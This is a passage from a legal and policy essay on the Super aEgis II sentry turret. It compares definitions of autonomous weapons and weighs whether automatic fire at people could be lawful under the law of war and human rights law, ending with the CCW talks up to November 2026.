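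That is stricter than the usual scheme, in which a human who can stop the gun is "on the loop". The stricter position is reasonable, because an operator who can only stop the gun has to notice a mistake before it fires. The entry is less convincing when it groups sentry guns with missile defences as weapons that act where human oversight is impossible or impractical, because the operator of a sentry gun often has several minutes to act.

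Brehm writes that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, three lawyers who oppose a ban, also hold that whether a weapon operates autonomously depends partly on how people operate and control it, and on the conditions around it. By that standard, the turret would stop being autonomous whenever its owner switched on the approval requirement.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) combines the two approaches. It proposes a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that the presence of people triggers them. DoDAAM designed the turret's automatic modes to fire at people, so the ban would probably apply whatever mode the customer chose. The company could presumably comply by removing those modes.

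Applied to the turret's three modes, these approaches give different results:

| Approach | Human approves each shot | Human can override | No real-time supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Probably autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| *Warfare* | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| ICRC proposal | Probably banned | Banned | Banned |

The December draft would allow states to use a weapon that counts as autonomous if they could do so within the law of war and with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Requiring a person to approve every shot is about the easiest way to meet the second condition.

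A broad definition would therefore place little burden on the turret's reported users. It would also bring the gun under the draft's provisions on testing, training and legal review, and states would review any modification that significantly affected how it identifies, selects or engages targets. A software update that enabled the gun to recognise uniforms would very likely require such a review. It is less clear whether switching the gun to automatic would count as a modification, and it would help for a treaty to make this explicit.

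### Will buyers restrain themselves?

If customers did ask DoDAAM for a human to approve each shot, armies may not want fully autonomous weapons even when a company offers them. Boulanin and Verbruggen come close to this argument. They list military distrust among the obstacles to greater autonomy and give examples from other weapons. The United States worked on LOCAAS, a small self-guided attack weapon, from 1990 to 2007, then cancelled it, reportedly in part because it would have operated fully autonomously. The Harop, a successor to the Harpy, has both automatic and human-approved modes. When Azerbaijan used it in combat in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop.

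This is evidence of restraint, but the Harpy's customers bought a weapon that needs no human approval. The Harpy attacks radars, which are much harder to confuse with civilians. Buyers' caution seems to depend on what the weapon attacks and how embarrassing a mistake would be.

The bigger weakness of the argument is that one buyer's caution does not bind other buyers. An air base in the Gulf that requires approval today might drop the requirement after an attack, and DoDAAM's next customer might never impose one. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons aimed at people, and that police forces could also obtain them.

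The Bullfrog, the US Marine Corps' new anti-drone gun, also fires only on an operator's command, according to its maker. It will be another test of whether users keep that restriction. If they eventually let it fire at drones automatically, perhaps only a setting or an order will stop it from firing at people without approval too. The ICRC's proposals would ban automatic fire at people but could still allow it at objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks.

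At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, Russia's delegate agreed that human control was important but saw no convincing case for new restrictions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). He said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise that control. This would work well if every state behaved as DoDAAM says its customers did, but a treaty is mainly useful for dealing with states that would not.

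### Would automatic fire be legal?

Boulanin and Verbruggen report a dispute about whether anyone could lawfully use a sentry gun in fully automatic mode. Some hold that this is necessarily unlawful because the gun cannot tell civilians from soldiers or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain. Others hold that it would be lawful in places where the owner can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and where the circumstances make force proportionate, with the DMZ as the usual example.

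Brehm's 2017 study, which Boulanin and Verbruggen cite on this dispute, quotes several people who hold the second view. Velez-Green, writing about Samsung's SGR-A1, said the DMZ was so heavily fortified that it contained no civilians. A Samsung engineer said, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

The DMZ is not that empty. Brehm points to a North Korean soldier who walked across it to defect in 2015, and to a South Korean civilian, wanted for assault, who had crossed it by October 2009. South Korea also has a farming village, Daeseong-dong, inside the zone.

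The defecting soldier is the harder case for the gun. The assumption that everyone in the zone is a combatant would be correct, but shooting the soldier could still be a crime. Brehm (2019) explains in *Targeting people* that attackers must spare anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their target. Keeping civilians out of the zone does not help with either duty.

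The turret can broadcast a warning, but it would then have to recognise whether a person was surrendering in response. Raised hands are fairly easy to recognise, and the SGR-A1 could reportedly do so. A frightened soldier might instead freeze, or run toward the nearest lights. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Brehm cites, argues that signs of surrender depend on context and that recognising them requires working out what a person intends.

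The example of the defector does not show that automatic fire is always unlawful, because the law of war may allow an army to shoot an enemy soldier who crosses silently at night and gives no sign of surrendering. But most people who try to cross are reportedly seeking asylum, and an army that knows this can hardly assume that each new arrival has come for some other reason.

A lost farmer remains a civilian, and the case for automatic fire rests on the assumption that no such person will turn up. The European Court of Human Rights has considered a similar case. Turkish forces had laid mines around their station, inside a fence with warning signs, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg after following his sheep in. Brehm recounts that the court accepted the mines' purpose of protecting the station, but ruled in 2006 that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life, because a fence, signs and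 a warning to the villagers were clearly insufficient on grazing land.

Brehm infers that anyone who uses a weapon with such broad triggers must keep away everybody it might unlawfully kill. The court relied on a treaty that did not exist when the events took place, which weakens the precedent. Still, a gun that fires on any warm, moving person has much the same problem as those mines.

### Is the law of war even the right law?

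The argument about an empty DMZ also assumes that the law of war applies. Outside active fighting, guarding a border or an airfield is closer to police work, for which human rights law sets much stricter limits. Under those limits, a guard may use lethal force only if it is absolutely necessary against a particular person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, so a person's presence in a forbidden area is not enough to justify it.

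One of Brehm's cases concerns a Cypriot border guard who crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart. The European Court held that the authorities still had to decide whether lethal force was absolutely necessary, even against someone in an enemy uniform. DoDAAM's reported plan to recognise uniforms would not meet this requirement, because correctly identifying the guard's uniform would not have made it lawful to shoot him.

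East Germany had put mines and automatic-firing devices along its border, in clearly marked zones. The court found that using them flagrantly infringed human rights, partly because their effect was automatic and indiscriminate. The comparison has limits, because the court was judging a whole system that stopped people from leaving their own country, and an air base has a far better reason to keep people out.

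Brehm argues that keeping intruders out of an airfield or a power plant, the kinds of sites the turret reportedly guards in the Gulf, could hardly justify automated killing. A remote gun also removes one of the main justifications for deadly force. Guards may sometimes kill an intruder to save their own lives, but an intruder a kilometre away from an unmanned gun is not threatening a guard.

These European judgments are useful mainly as examples of how judges have handled the same problem. They do not bind South Korea, Qatar or the UAE.

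Automatic fire is easier to justify legally at a military base during a war, when soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, without waiting for each one to become an immediate threat. Some judgement is still required, and lawyers disagree about how much of it a commander can exercise in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher, whose position Brehm describes, envisage algorithms that measure doubt and hold fire when it exceeds a set level. Lieblich and Benvenisti reply that nobody can determine in advance what will be reasonable in a given attack, so a human must be able to adjust the decision as events unfold.

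That objection would hold even if sensors were far better. A gun that identified every soldier correctly would still be carrying out a decision someone made hours earlier, perhaps before the enemy started to surrender. A standard commentary on the Geneva Convention for prisoners of war applies a similar principle to camps, where guards may not open fire automatically even if a prisoner crosses an established "death line".

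Margulies takes a position in between. He would limit the area and time in which the weapon operates independently and have people check it frequently, but he would not require a human to approve every shot. Brehm reaches a similar conclusion for combat, but holds that outside combat a person must be actively involved in every use of force.

Those who say that legality depends on where the gun is used are probably right, but the DMZ is a poor example for them. A stronger example would be a gun used for a few hours to cover a narrow strip in front of a base under attack, with someone watching who can stop it.

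### What had states agreed by the end of 2026?

Campaigners for a ban use the turret to warn how little separates a gun that needs a person's order to fire from one that fires on its own. They have not needed to claim that the turret already kills by itself, and Slijper acknowledges in a briefing for PAX that a person has to fire it.

By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) was urging states to turn the CCW talks into action. It counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text.

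The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It includes a definition of autonomous weapons, but the wording may differ from the December draft, since UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the chair, dated 31 August, on the paragraph containing the definition. The week after the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to a UN transcript of the talks, Türkiye was willing to join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations.

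The July draft already lacked two provisions that would have mattered for sentry guns. The December draft had called on states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, would exclude automatic fire at people. The ICRC objected that the July draft had dropped this restriction and did not ban autonomous weapons that target humans.

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots called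 the result a "watered-down mandate".

An owner who switched a Super aEgis II to automatic today would break no treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons. The law of war and human rights law would still apply, but a court probably wouldn't have to decide what they require until the gun had shot someone.
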